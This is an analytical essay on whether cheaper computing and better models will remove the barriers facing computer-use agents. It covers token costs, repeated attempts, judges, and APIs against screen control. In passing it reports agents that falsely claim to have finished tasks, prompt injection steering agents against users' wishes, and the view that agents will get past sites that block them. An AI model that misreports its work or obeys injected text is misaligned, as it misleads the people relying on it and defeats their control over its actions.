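# Will cheaper computing and more efficient models remove the limits on what AI agents can do on computers?

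## How an AI agent operates a computer, and what can stop it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by repeatedly observing the machine's state and issuing actions. It typically works through the graphical interface of windows, buttons and menus that human users see. The model receives a screenshot and responds with a click or a few keystrokes. This became practical only recently. In October 2024, when the AI company Anthropic released a new version of its Claude model, the software developer Simon Willison noted that earlier models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could not give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot. They therefore had no reliable way to direct a mouse.

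AI agents are appealing because they work through a program's existing interface, so the software needs no changes. Older automation, such as macros and scripts, often needs a special connector for each program or breaks when a page changes. Browserbase, which sells browsers for agents to run in, claims in *What's the big deal about computer use?* that an agent should be able to do any task a person can do through the interface. In practice, agents have been slow, expensive and prone to error, and some systems block them. Many people expect cheaper computing and better models to solve all of these problems. Judging whether they will requires looking at what happens each time an agent clicks.

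### One turn of the loop

The model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it operates the computer only through a harness. *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the harness as the scaffolding around a model: the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of what the model receives.

The harness first takes a screenshot, which the model receives as tokens, the units of text or image data in which providers count and price a model's input and output. Anthropic's *Vision* says that each image token for Claude covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels takes 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens. Other providers' models use similar numbers of tokens. For example, OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens, or about half a cent, for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

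The model then reasons in text about what it sees and requests an action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and zooming in on part of the screen. A click request contains the action's name and two coordinates, such as 412 and 96, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. If the harness shrank the screenshot from 1920 by 1080 to 1280 by 720, it has to multiply both coordinates by 1.5 before it clicks. If it skips this step, it will click too far up and to the left, however good the model is.

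The harness sends the machine simulated mouse and keyboard events, generated by software. The program on the screen reacts, the harness takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. It ends when the model answers in plain text without requesting an action, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of cycles. OpenAI and Google, in *Computer use*, document essentially the same loop.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write it as a formula:

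*a*ₜ ~ π(*g*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, and *m*ₜ is what it retains from earlier steps. The model, π, uses these to assign probabilities to possible next actions, and the action *a*ₜ is sampled from those probabilities. Much of the expense of running an agent comes from how it observes the computer (*o*) and how much it retains from earlier steps (*m*).

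### Changing an address

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to change the street address of a customer named Ortiz in a database that runs in a web browser. The job might take five calls to the model.

| Call | What the screenshot shows | What the model requests | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer list, with a search box | Click the box, type "Ortiz", press Return | 5,700 |
| 2 | Two customers named Ortiz | Click the row with the right customer number | 6,900 |
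| 3 | The customer's record | Click "Edit" beside the address | 8,100 |
| 4 | A form with the old address | Select the old street, type the new one, click "Save" | 9,300 |
| 5 | The record, with a notice that the change went through | No action; the model reports to the clerk | 10,500 |

In calls 1 and 4, the model requests three actions at once. Anthropic tells developers to run them in order and stop at the first failure. But a click on the wrong field may not register as a failure. The text then goes into whichever field has focus, and the model can detect the mistake from the next screenshot but may miss it.

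The last column grows because the harness sends the whole history with every call. Each request carries about 4,500 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, plus every screenshot so far at roughly 1,200 tokens each. The table leaves out the text of the exchange, which usually takes far fewer tokens than the screenshots. In *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is using more tokens than I expected*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer measured one step at 2,322 image tokens and 71 text tokens.

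If *F* is the fixed part of each call's input and *S* is the size of a screenshot, both in tokens, then *n* calls need *nF* + *S* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of *n*. Five calls need 40,500 tokens, while fifty calls need 1,755,000, about 43 times as many.

The price per token is what a provider charges for each token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. The cost per task is the total spent on one attempt, which is the number of tokens used times the price per token. The address change would cost about 16 cents for input, plus 2 cents for output if the model writes 200 tokens per call. The fifty-call job would cost $7.02 for input alone.

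Providers reduce this growth with caching, which stores the history so that the model doesn't have to process it again on every call. The input cost still rises with the square of the number of calls, but from a much smaller base. On Opus 5.5, storing a token costs 25% more than the ordinary input price, and each later reading costs 5% of the ordinary price. If every re-reading comes from the cache, the input for the fifty-call job falls from $7.02 to about 66 cents.

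Developers can also discard old screenshots. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) suggests keeping the latest three and discarding the rest in batches of 25, because well under 100 screenshots will fill a model that can hold 200,000 tokens. The agent then loses anything it had not written down, including what it had already tried. Anthropic advises against discarding screenshots with its newest models, because removing one also invalidates the reasoning that the model recorded after it.

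### Other ways in

Instead of looking at pixels, an agent can often read a window or web page through its accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, fields and labels. Developers provide this tree for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind people. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a tool that gives each item in the tree a reference. The model can ask for a click on the "Save" button by its reference, and the harness finds the button even if its position has changed. The model can also set the value of a form field directly, without typing. For content with no useful entry in the tree, such as a drawing surface, an embedded video or a remote desktop window, the model has to use screenshots and coordinates.

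The page's full code, which underlies the tree, contains more information and is much longer. Browserbase counted 27,000 tokens in the raw code of its own landing page and 6,000 in a trimmed version, and Bai and colleagues cite raw pages of up to 800,000 tokens. Anthropic says a tree often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot, but Browserbase's trimmed page uses about five times as many as the screenshot calculated above. Code can also mislead an agent, since it may contain a "Buy" button without showing that a pop-up covers it.

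The model can also write a script. OpenAI recommends this over requesting clicks one at a time for its GPT-6 Astra model, and a single script can hold several actions, a loop or a condition. A script may still simulate mouse and keyboard input, but in bulk. The savings can be large when work repeats. Bai and colleagues describe ActionEngine, a system that cut the cost from $0.71 to $0.06 by turning recurring screen work into reusable programs.

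Structured access means any way for an agent to read or change a program's data without using the screen. It includes the command line, where a user types commands instead of clicking, and scripts that edit files directly. It also includes the API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can use to call another. If the customer database has an API, the agent might carry out the clerk's request with a single command containing the customer number and new address, without having to find the right row or check where the cursor is.

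### Four kinds of barrier

What stops an agent is a lack of skill, cost, speed or permission.

An agent needs skill at seeing the screen, planning, and recovering from errors. Anthropic points out that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very sharp display shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280 by 720 screenshot. Some drop-down menus don't appear in the screenshot at all. Planning depends on knowing how a program works. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave agents 369 tasks on real computers. The best agent at the time completed about one in eight, and agents struggled mainly with locating things on the screen and knowing how to operate the software. Recovering from an error requires noticing it, and Anthropic still warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

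One common measure of a model's skill is its time horizon, the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, puts the figure for GPT-5, a model from 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes of human work. GPT-5's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon is only a loose guide to how well an agent will handle a web form.

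Cost per task counts a single attempt, so the cost of a success also depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, and somebody has to catch the failures. Using fewer tokens can cause more failures. When the developer on Google's forum lowered the image resolution, the model began to click in the wrong places. The useful figure for comparisons over time is the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of capability on a given date. If the cheapest agent that completes 70% of some set of tasks costs $1 per task in January and 20 cents in December, that price has fallen by 80%.

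The cost of a task can fall even while the price per token rises. On an updated version of the OSWorld test, Anthropic found that its Opus 4.7 model at its lowest reasoning setting scored about as well as the smaller Sonnet 4.6 at its highest, while using around a tenth of the tokens per task. Even at double the price per token, Opus would cost about a fifth as much per task.

Waiting limits an agent's speed, because every cycle includes a screenshot, a call to the model and a pause while the program responds. Anthropic recommends its computer use tool for work where speed is not critical, such as gathering information in the background. Sending actions in batches reduces the number of calls to the model, but if the first click misses, the remaining actions may fail too. Anthropic also offers a mode in which Opus 5.5 writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the normal price per token, but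 this doesn't make web pages load faster.

Permission covers logins, blocking, the law and the trust of whoever owns the machine or account. Someone has to choose to give an agent a password before it can log in. Websites may try to detect and block automated visitors, and Xie and colleagues provide instructions for users whose test agents are flagged as bots. AI companies also set limits. Anthropic restricts Claude's ability to create accounts and post on social media, and OpenAI advises developers to keep a list of allowed sites and to have the user confirm purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse. When Claude runs on a person's own desktop, Anthropic confines it to the applications that the person approves, and the person can stop it by pressing Escape.

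Some of this caution is a response to prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page contains instructions aimed at the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows such instructions against the user's wishes. Better models could reduce this concern and earn more trust. Other barriers don't depend on how good the agent is. For example, an agent that made no mistakes, responded instantly and cost nothing would still need someone to give it the password to get past a login page.

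### What "erased" could mean

The claim that cheaper computing will remove these barriers could mean three things. First, agents might become as reliable, cheap and fast as a practised clerk at using the screen, including finding the right Ortiz record, filling in the form and catching their own mistakes. Second, agents might no longer need the screen, because the database offers an API that they can use instead of the form. Third, agents might be allowed to use any system a person may use, with the clerk's login and without being blocked by websites.

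Any of these can happen without the others. A software vendor's terms can forbid automated access even to an agent that fills in forms perfectly. A vendor can open an API for address changes while agents are still clumsy with its on-screen form. An employer can give every password to an agent that picks the wrong Ortiz one time in ten. Cheaper computing most directly improves how well agents use the screen, because they can take sharper screenshots, reason for longer and retry more often. An API requires a vendor willing to build it and let agents use it. Access requires someone's consent, and cheaper tokens don't by themselves give anyone a reason to grant it.

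## The case that cheaper, better models will remove the barriers

The trend argument starts from falling prices and ends with open software. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each year, a given level of capability gets cheaper to buy.
2. Cheaper capability pays for more reasoning, more checking and more attempts at each task.
3. More reasoning, checking and attempts raise the share of tasks that an agent completes.
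4. Software built for people is open to any agent that can use it as well as a person does.
5. So the barriers that interfaces put in an agent's way are temporary.

Premise 1 is about price at fixed performance, and premises 2 and 3 explain how spending makes agents more skilled. Premise 4 extends the argument to software without an API. A vendor has to keep its screens usable for its own customers, and a good enough agent can fill in any form that a clerk can, so nobody has to persuade the vendor to build an API.

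### Who makes the argument

Premise 4 comes from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the screen, mouse and keyboard as a "universal interface" that lets one model use any software made for people. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (2024) says that developers used to build special tools to suit the model, but now "we can make the model fit the tools". Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the model coped with others, which is some evidence that the skill transfers. Both companies charge by the token, and working through screenshots uses a lot of tokens.

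Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) made the business case in *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers*, an essay published in August 2025 by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that office work was hard to automate because many programs have no API or a restricted one, including the Epic, SAP and Oracle systems that many large organisations run on, and that an agent can operate these programs through the screen. They concede that agents were then too slow and expensive to compete with people, but expected substantial improvement within 6 to 18 months, or by February 2027 at the latest. They also doubt that a general agent could use a company's customised SAP screens without extra training or instructions, which they expect startups to provide. The firm invests in startups, and they end the essay by inviting people building such agents to get in touch.

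Some programmers who use agents make a blunter version of this argument. They think websites that block agents will eventually fail to keep them out, because agents are limited mainly by the tokens and time they use, and both will shrink. These programmers also have an interest in the outcome, since they want their agents to work on the sites they visit. Their version stretches the argument, because a site that blocks agents has refused them access, which is different from being hard for them to use.

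### What the Bitter Lesson supports

Agent developers often appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). The essay looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into their systems. That helps at first but then stops helping, and a cruder method with far more computation overtakes it. His examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the same thing happened about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

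Applied to computer use, the lesson seems to favour the trend argument. A connector written for one program relies on human knowledge built in by hand. A model that learns to use screens in general improves with more computation, so it should eventually outperform connectors.

But Sutton does not discuss which interface a general method should use, and some developers draw the opposite conclusion from his essay. Gregor Zunic co-founded Browser Use, which makes software for agents that operate web browsers. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, he argues for giving the model almost complete freedom and adding restrictions only where tests show a need. In a later post, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, he argues that ready-made commands for clicking, typing and scrolling are one more set of human assumptions, and that the model does better with direct access to the commands that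 control the Chrome browser. He describes an agent that found it had no command for uploading a file, wrote one, hit a size limit of about 10 megabytes, and rewrote the command to send the file in pieces.

*Evolving computer use with code*, from Browserbase, which sells browsers for agents, similarly reports that models trained to click on coordinates missed buttons when the browser window changed size, and that letting models write code worked better. The Bitter Lesson therefore supports favoring general models over hand-built tools, but it gives no reason to think those models will keep using a mouse.

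The comparison with games has another weakness. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. Search worked in chess and Go partly because the rules determine who won, which a program can check with almost no computation, and because the program can try a million moves without making any of them on the real board. An agent working in a customer database has neither advantage unless somebody provides it.

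### Turning cheap attempts into skill

The simplest kind of search for a computer-use agent is to try the whole task several times and keep the best result. For the clerk who wants to update Ortiz's address, the harness makes three identical copies of the machine, including the database, and starts the agent on each. The model samples its actions, so the runs diverge, and one may open the wrong customer's record while another opens the right one. When all three have finished, a checker compares the results and picks one, and the harness discards the others.

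Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that the attempts are independent, and that the checker never makes a mistake. The chance of getting a good result from *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.6, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% with three attempts and 99.0% with five. An agent too unreliable to trust with customer records becomes fairly dependable for three times the money. If the price at fixed performance then falls by two thirds, three attempts cost what one used to. This is the best part of the trend argument because it shows how lower prices alone could make agents more skilled.

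In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) generated many runs of an agent on real desktop software and compared them. They work at Simular, a company that develops computer-use agents, and their Agent S3 can click through a program or write code when that looks easier. Generating the runs was simple, but comparing them was hard because a run can include 100 screenshots, most of them irrelevant to whether the task succeeded.

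The researchers turned each run into a short account of what changed. For every action, a model receives the action, screenshots from before and after it, a mark showing where the pointer acted and an enlarged view of that spot, then writes down the effect. These notes and the run's first and last screenshots form what the researchers call a behavior narrative. A judge, also a language model, compares all the narratives side by side and chooses one.

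On 361 OSWorld tasks, Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed 62.6% in a single attempt and 69.9% when a judge chose among ten attempts. Choosing among five GPT-5 runs and five Claude Opus 4.5 runs raised that to 72.6%, about the same as the 72.36% that people scored. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, choosing among ten runs raised the score from 49.8% to 60.2%. Most of that gain came from comparing the runs directly, since a judge that graded each of the ten separately reached only 50.4%.

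Premises 2 and 3 therefore hold in this case, but the extra attempts cost money. Each GPT-5 run cost $0.72. For 100 tasks, single attempts cost $72 and produce about 63 successes, while ten attempts per task cost $720 and produce about 70. Each extra success costs about $89, not counting the narratives and the judge. The same researchers gained more by improving the agent's design. They dropped a separate planning layer from their previous agent and added the ability to write code, which raised its single-attempt score from 48.8% to 62.6% and halved the number of model calls.

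### What extra computing did for small models

Computing can also be used for things other than whole runs. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Lee and Choi tested several of these uses on small open models that an organisation could run on its own hardware. They used the same 361 OSWorld tasks and gave the agents only screenshots.

Giving the agents a memory of earlier screenshots helped at first. Without it, they completed about 18% of tasks on average and often clicked the same menu repeatedly. One earlier screenshot raised the figure to over 25%, and four raised it to 28.6%. Eight lowered it slightly, to 27.2%, and cost more.

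Allowing more steps helped much less. Lee and Choi raised the limit from 15 to 100, and most models' success rates barely changed. Fewer agents ran out of steps, but more stopped and reported success on tasks they hadn't completed. This may be worse for the person relying on the agent, who can at least see when an agent is stuck.

Splitting the work between a model that planned and a model that clicked lowered the success rate, partly because the planner produced instructions in a format the harness couldn't read. Generating several plans at each step and choosing among them recovered some of the loss, but token use rose much faster than the success rate.

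These results don't contradict Simular's, since Lee and Choi never ran whole tasks in parallel. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did that with a small open model, its score rose from 33.3% to 40.9% with the same model writing and judging the narratives, and to 51.5% with GPT-5 in both roles. More than half of the larger gain came from the stronger checker. Larger models may also make better use of extra steps, as OpenAI found that its agent's OSWorld score improved when it could take more of them. Defenders of the trend argument can add that next year's cheap model may match this year's expensive one. But then the improvement has to come from better models, and premise 3 holds only for agents that can already notice and repair their mistakes.

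### Where the arithmetic breaks

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt fails independently of the others. In practice, attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted how often at least one of four GPT-5 runs succeeded, which is the success rate a perfect checker could have achieved by choosing among the runs. The Next Web (2026) gives comparable figures for APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks from the company Mercor. Greyling's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Computer Use Agent* cites much more encouraging results for an OpenAI model on property-tax websites.

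| Test | Success on one attempt | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, GPT-5 | 62.6% | 74.7% in four | 98.0% |
| APEX-Agents, best models in January 2026 | Under 25% | About 40% in eight | Up to 90% |
| Property-tax websites, GPT-5.4 | 95% | 100% in three | 99.99% |

The gap arises because an agent's chance of success varies between tasks, which an average doesn't show. Suppose an agent always completes six tasks out of ten and never completes the other four. Its success rate is 60%, and more attempts won't raise it. If it instead has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the rest, its average is again 60%, and three attempts at each task raise its success rate to 83%, well short of 93.6%.

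Real agents fall in between. The Simular figures imply that, in ten attempts at each of 361 tasks, GPT-5 completed about 128 tasks every time, completed 159 some of the time, and never completed about 74. Even a perfect judge choosing among the attempts would therefore have succeeded on only about 80% of the tasks. OpenAI published a similar spread for its 2025 agent, which built a shopping list in ten tries out of ten but found a suitable house on a property site in only three. The agent also found a concert hall in three tries out of ten, but this rose to eight when the request spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters, an improvement that several more attempts might not have produced.

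Mixing models helps because different models fail on different tasks. When four models each tried the OSWorld tasks once, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of them. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes another approach, in which teams of ten agents share notes on a forum as they work. Several teams work separately, and the best result from any team counts. The method needs an automatic scorer to find that result, and office work usually lacks one.

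A successful run among the candidates helps only if the checker picks it. Choosing from the four models' runs, Simular's judge picked a successful one on only 68.4% of tasks, 12 points below the share where at least one run succeeded. With ten GPT-5 runs, it chose correctly on 78.4% of the 159 tasks where the choice mattered, against about 62% for picking at random. After rechecking the 35 apparent errors, the researchers put the true figure at 92.8%, because OSWorld's scoring scripts reject some valid solutions. They rechecked only the failures, so this correction could only raise the score.

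Some of the remaining errors were small and hard to see. In one run, a model missed the minus sign in a photo setting of −17 and recorded it as 17. In another task, an agent didn't notice that its code had already hidden the right spreadsheet rows, and it kept clicking. The judge preferred this busier run because it produced a more convincing narrative.

More attempts can't make up for a checker that passes bad work, a problem that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines for software tests and language-model judges. Suppose the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a result, and the checker accepts every correct result but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted result is correct is

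*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, this is 88%. For a harder task, with *p* = 0.1, it is 36%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which gave agents one retry after a failed attempt, likewise places the remaining room for improvement in choosing between attempts rather than producing more of them.

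Running a task several times and keeping the best attempt is risky when actions can't be undone, unless each attempt has its own copy of everything it might change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that attempts on a person's live desktop can interfere with one another, and that separate virtual machines don't solve this when the attempts share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart. If each attempt has a 10% chance of emailing the wrong customer, three attempts have a 27% chance of doing so at least once, and picking the best attempt afterwards won't unsend the email. An agent can stop before the final click and wait for approval, as OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to do before submitting an order or sending an email. But a person then has to check the action, and human time doesn't get cheaper when tokens do.

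More attempts don't help when an agent has no chance of completing a task, because if *p* is zero, then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is zero for every *n*. Sometimes the agent lacks a skill, which a better model may acquire, and sometimes it lacks permission, because nobody has granted it a login or the site turns agents away. When Zunic offered a Mac Mini to the first person to find a task his agent couldn't do, he excluded captchas, which are tests meant to keep bots out, and logins that require a second proof of identity.

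### What has to be true

The trend argument depends on cost per task continuing to fall, agents becoming fast enough, and their skill continuing to rise. Cost per attempt would have to fall tenfold before ten attempts at a task cost what one does now. In the Simular test, the gain from extra attempts was seven percentage points.

Speed has to improve separately. Half of the GPT-5 runs in that test took longer than ten minutes. Running ten at once avoids a tenfold wait, but the user still has to wait for the slowest run to finish and then for the judge.

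The agent's skill matters most. Cheaper computing allows more attempts, which can make an agent more dependable on tasks it sometimes completes. But only a better model or better instructions will help with the fifth of OSWorld tasks where all ten attempts failed.

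## The case that agents will go around the screen instead of mastering it

The trend argument depends on agents continuing to click and getting better at it. A rival view is that clicking is a stopgap, and that agents will never have to master the screen because most of the work will move to APIs, scripts and files. The customer database displays Ortiz's address on a screen only because a person needs to see it, and an agent with structured access can read it directly.

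Some people who build browser agents hold this view. In the blog post *Computers controlling web browsers*, the developer jamiedubs calls these agents a "stop-gap" for sites that have no API and don't mind bots. David Mlcoch, who co-founded the browser-agent company Asteroid, advises in Sacra's *APIs First Browser Agents Fallback*, "If you can use APIs, use APIs."

The view is right only if structured access works better than the screen where such access is available, and if it already exists, or soon will, for most of the work. The evidence for the first condition is much stronger than for the second.

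### One admin panel, two ways in

Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares using the screen with calling an API on one web application, an admin panel with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. Reflex has a stake in the result because it makes a framework for building such applications, and the framework's enterprise edition includes a plugin that generates an API from the code the buttons run.

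Two agents running on the same Claude Sonnet model had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark the latest pending order as delivered. One used the Browser Use software to take screenshots and click. The other called functions such as "list_customers" and "update_order".

Given a six-sentence request, the API agent finished in eight calls. The screen agent accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on, missing the other three because it never scrolled down the page. Reflex then wrote a 14-step walkthrough that named each menu item, tab and form field to use, and the screen agent succeeded in all three trials with it.

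| Average per run | Screen, with walkthrough | API, without walkthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 |
| Time | about 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Input tokens | 550,976 | 12,151 |
| Output tokens | 37,962 | 934 |

The "45x" in the title is the ratio of input tokens used through the screen to those used through the API. The screen runs ranged from 407,000 to 751,000 input tokens, while the API runs hardly varied. Claude Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, completed the task through the API in under eight seconds but failed through the screen. Reflex attributes the failure to the output format that Browser Use required, so it isn't evidence that Haiku can't read a screen.

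Reflex says the missed reviews were "not a model problem", because nothing in the screenshot showed that there was more to see. Palash Awasthi, who wrote up the test, posted it on the forum Hacker News under the username palashawas, in the thread *Computer Use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs*. A reader called svnt disagreed with Reflex's explanation, writing that the model had failed to understand that it could scroll and that the walkthrough then made it use several times as many tokens. Awasthi called this "a fair point" and promised more runs with an instruction to scroll.

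The critic seems to be right. A model can learn to scroll down a list, and the one tested was already about a year old when the results appeared. It was the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, according to the notes that accompany the code, Reflex's *Browser agent vs API agent benchmark*.

The same notes show that the API agent had help too. The plugin generated the basic functions, but a person wrote about thirty lines of code that combined them into convenient tools. One of these tools, "update_order", loads the order, sets its status and saves it. In effect, the tools gave the API agent part of the walkthrough that the screen agent got in its prompt. Reflex also warns against drawing general conclusions from a single task.

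### What cheaper tokens do to the gap

At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the average screen run costs $2.22 ($1.65 for input and $0.57 for output), while the API run costs $0.05. The screen total excludes about 529,000 tokens per run that the model re-read from a cache. Those tokens would add $0.16 if priced at a tenth of the ordinary input rate.

If token prices fall and the agents keep using the same number of tokens, both costs fall in proportion:

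| Token prices | Screen | API | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 and $15 per million | $2.22 | $0.05 | 44 | $2.17 |
| A tenth of that | $0.22 | $0.005 | 44 | $0.22 |
| A hundredth of that | $0.02 | $0.0005 | 44 | $0.02 |

Cheaper computing leaves the screen just as wasteful relative to the API, but it may make the waste too small to matter, depending on how often the task runs. A manager who runs it twice a week won't notice 22 cents, but a company that runs it 10,000 times a day would still pay about $2,170 a day for using the screen.

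The choice also depends on what the API costs to build. Suppose an engineer charges $5,000 to build and test one. At the original prices, it pays for itself after about 2,300 runs. After a tenfold price cut, it takes about 23,000, so a firm that expects only a few thousand runs would save money by letting the agent click. This supports the trend argument, since cheap tokens make the inefficient route good enough for occasional work. But the cheaper models can also write code, and if they cut the cost of building the API to $500, it again pays for itself after about 2,300 runs.

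A price cut wouldn't shorten the 17 minutes, and it wouldn't write the walkthrough.

A better model might consistently take fewer steps, since in Reflex's three runs a single model took anywhere from 43 to 68 steps on the same pages. Reflex's argument that better models won't reduce the number of steps either, "because the step count is set by the interface," is therefore too strong. But a better model would still have to open the pages, which the API agent doesn't need to do.

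### From clicks to programs

OpenAI began recommending short programs over single clicks only in 2026. In June, it listed three ways to have a model operate a computer, with its click tool first and short programs third. By October, it had moved programs to the top of the list for GPT-6 Astra.

The click tool hasn't disappeared. In November, the first worked example in OpenAI's guide still had a model look at a screenshot and click to reveal a parcel's details. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model to customers for chores that people do on a screen, such as filling out online forms and updating customer records. But OpenAI tells developers that the model should fill in forms by writing a program.

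Such a program may still click on the screen, but the harness no longer has to call the model between clicks.

In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba measured how much this helps. In October they released a harness in which the model writes one short Python program per step. The harness runs the program and returns whatever it prints. The model gets a new screenshot only if it requests one.

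A program can also check results as it goes, which a batch of clicks can't. In one task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that copied an email draft from the screen, compared it with a saved version, and clicked "Send" only if the two matched. In another, a 64-line program updated the status of 29 sales leads and checked that the customers' other details hadn't changed. Clicking through those records one at a time would have taken dozens of calls to the model.

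The researchers tested the harness with eight existing models, without retraining them, on 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to the OSWorld test. The average partial score, which is the share of requirements met per task, rose from 45.3 to 64.9. The share of tasks where the agent met every requirement rose from about 20% to 31%. Agents took 53% fewer steps on average.

Programs account for only part of this gain, because the new harness also gave the models a command line, which the screen-only agents lacked. For three of the models, the researchers added the changes one at a time:

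| Partial score | Qwen3.8-Max | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only, several actions per step | 46.9 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 34.8 |
| Screen and command line | 57.2 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 54.6 |
| Programs that combine the two | 62.4 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 60.8 |
| Full harness | 64.0 | 57.7 | 64.9 | 62.2 |

The command line added about 20 points and programs added another 6. Most of the benefit came from having a second way to operate the computer, which is what we would expect if agents are going to work around the screen instead of mastering it.

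Weaker models gained the most. GLM-5.3-Flash rose from 29.6 to 64.9, close to the 67.1 that GPT-6 Astra scored with the screen alone. Qwen3.8-Flash reached 60.5 for about 38 cents per task, matching Claude Opus 5's screen-only score. A buyer could therefore get a similar improvement by changing how the agent operates the computer or by waiting for a much better model.

The screen-only runs also bear on Reflex's claim about step counts, because they show that the number of steps depends on the model as well as the interface. On the same tasks and with the same interface, Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 232 steps and GPT-6 Astra averaged 102.

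These tasks suit the command line better than much office work does. The Alibaba researchers left out the 26 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 that need the internet, so all the remaining work took place on a machine where the agent could run commands and open files. The customer database a clerk uses is usually on someone else's server. An agent with a command line on the clerk's computer can get to it only through an API, if the server offers one, or through the web page.

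### Reading the file instead of the picture

A screenshot can also leave out information that the task depends on. If a spreadsheet cell shows 1,240, someone may have typed that number, or a formula may have produced it. The two look identical in a screenshot, so better vision won't help a model tell them apart. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, base their design on this problem. They concede that a screen agent can select the cell to reveal the formula, but it has to choose to do so, and each check takes extra steps.

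A team at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, built a system whose main agent can't click. It works through the command line, Python and a file editor, and starts by looking for where each program keeps its data. If it finds it can reach something only through the screen, it passes that work to a second agent that can use a mouse. A third agent handles web pages, mostly by reading their code.

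When the main agent thinks it has finished, a separate checker inspects the saved files. The checker is given the original request but not the agent's account of what it did. In one task, the checker found that a calendar contained only 8 of the 14 events the agent was supposed to import.

This arrangement raised Claude Opus 4.8's full-completion score across all 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 from 20.6% to 26.9%, and its partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%. It also cut the cost per task from about $72 to $7.80. On the shorter tasks of the older OSWorld test, it barely changed the success rate (78.4% against 77.3%).

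The main agent called on the mouse-using agent in only 28 of the 108 tasks and about 1% of its steps. Two further tests complicate this apparently strong evidence for going around the screen.

In the first version, Yang and colleagues gave the model only a command line. Its partial score was 45.9%, compared with 54.8% when it used screenshots. The command-line version also lacked the checker and the helper agents, so the missing screen explains only part of the gap.

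In the second, they replaced only the mouse-using agent, with a smaller model that is much worse at long tasks. The partial score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%, below what Opus 4.8 achieved on its own with screenshots. That fall seems too large to come only from the 28 tasks that used the mouse in the original run, since each would have had to lose about 71 points on average. The main agent may have called for help in other tasks as well. On four other tests, with shorter or phone-based tasks, the swap hardly mattered. Still, the fall on the long tasks suggests that a few steps on the screen, such as dismissing a dialog box, can decide whether a long task succeeds, even when the agent does the rest in code.

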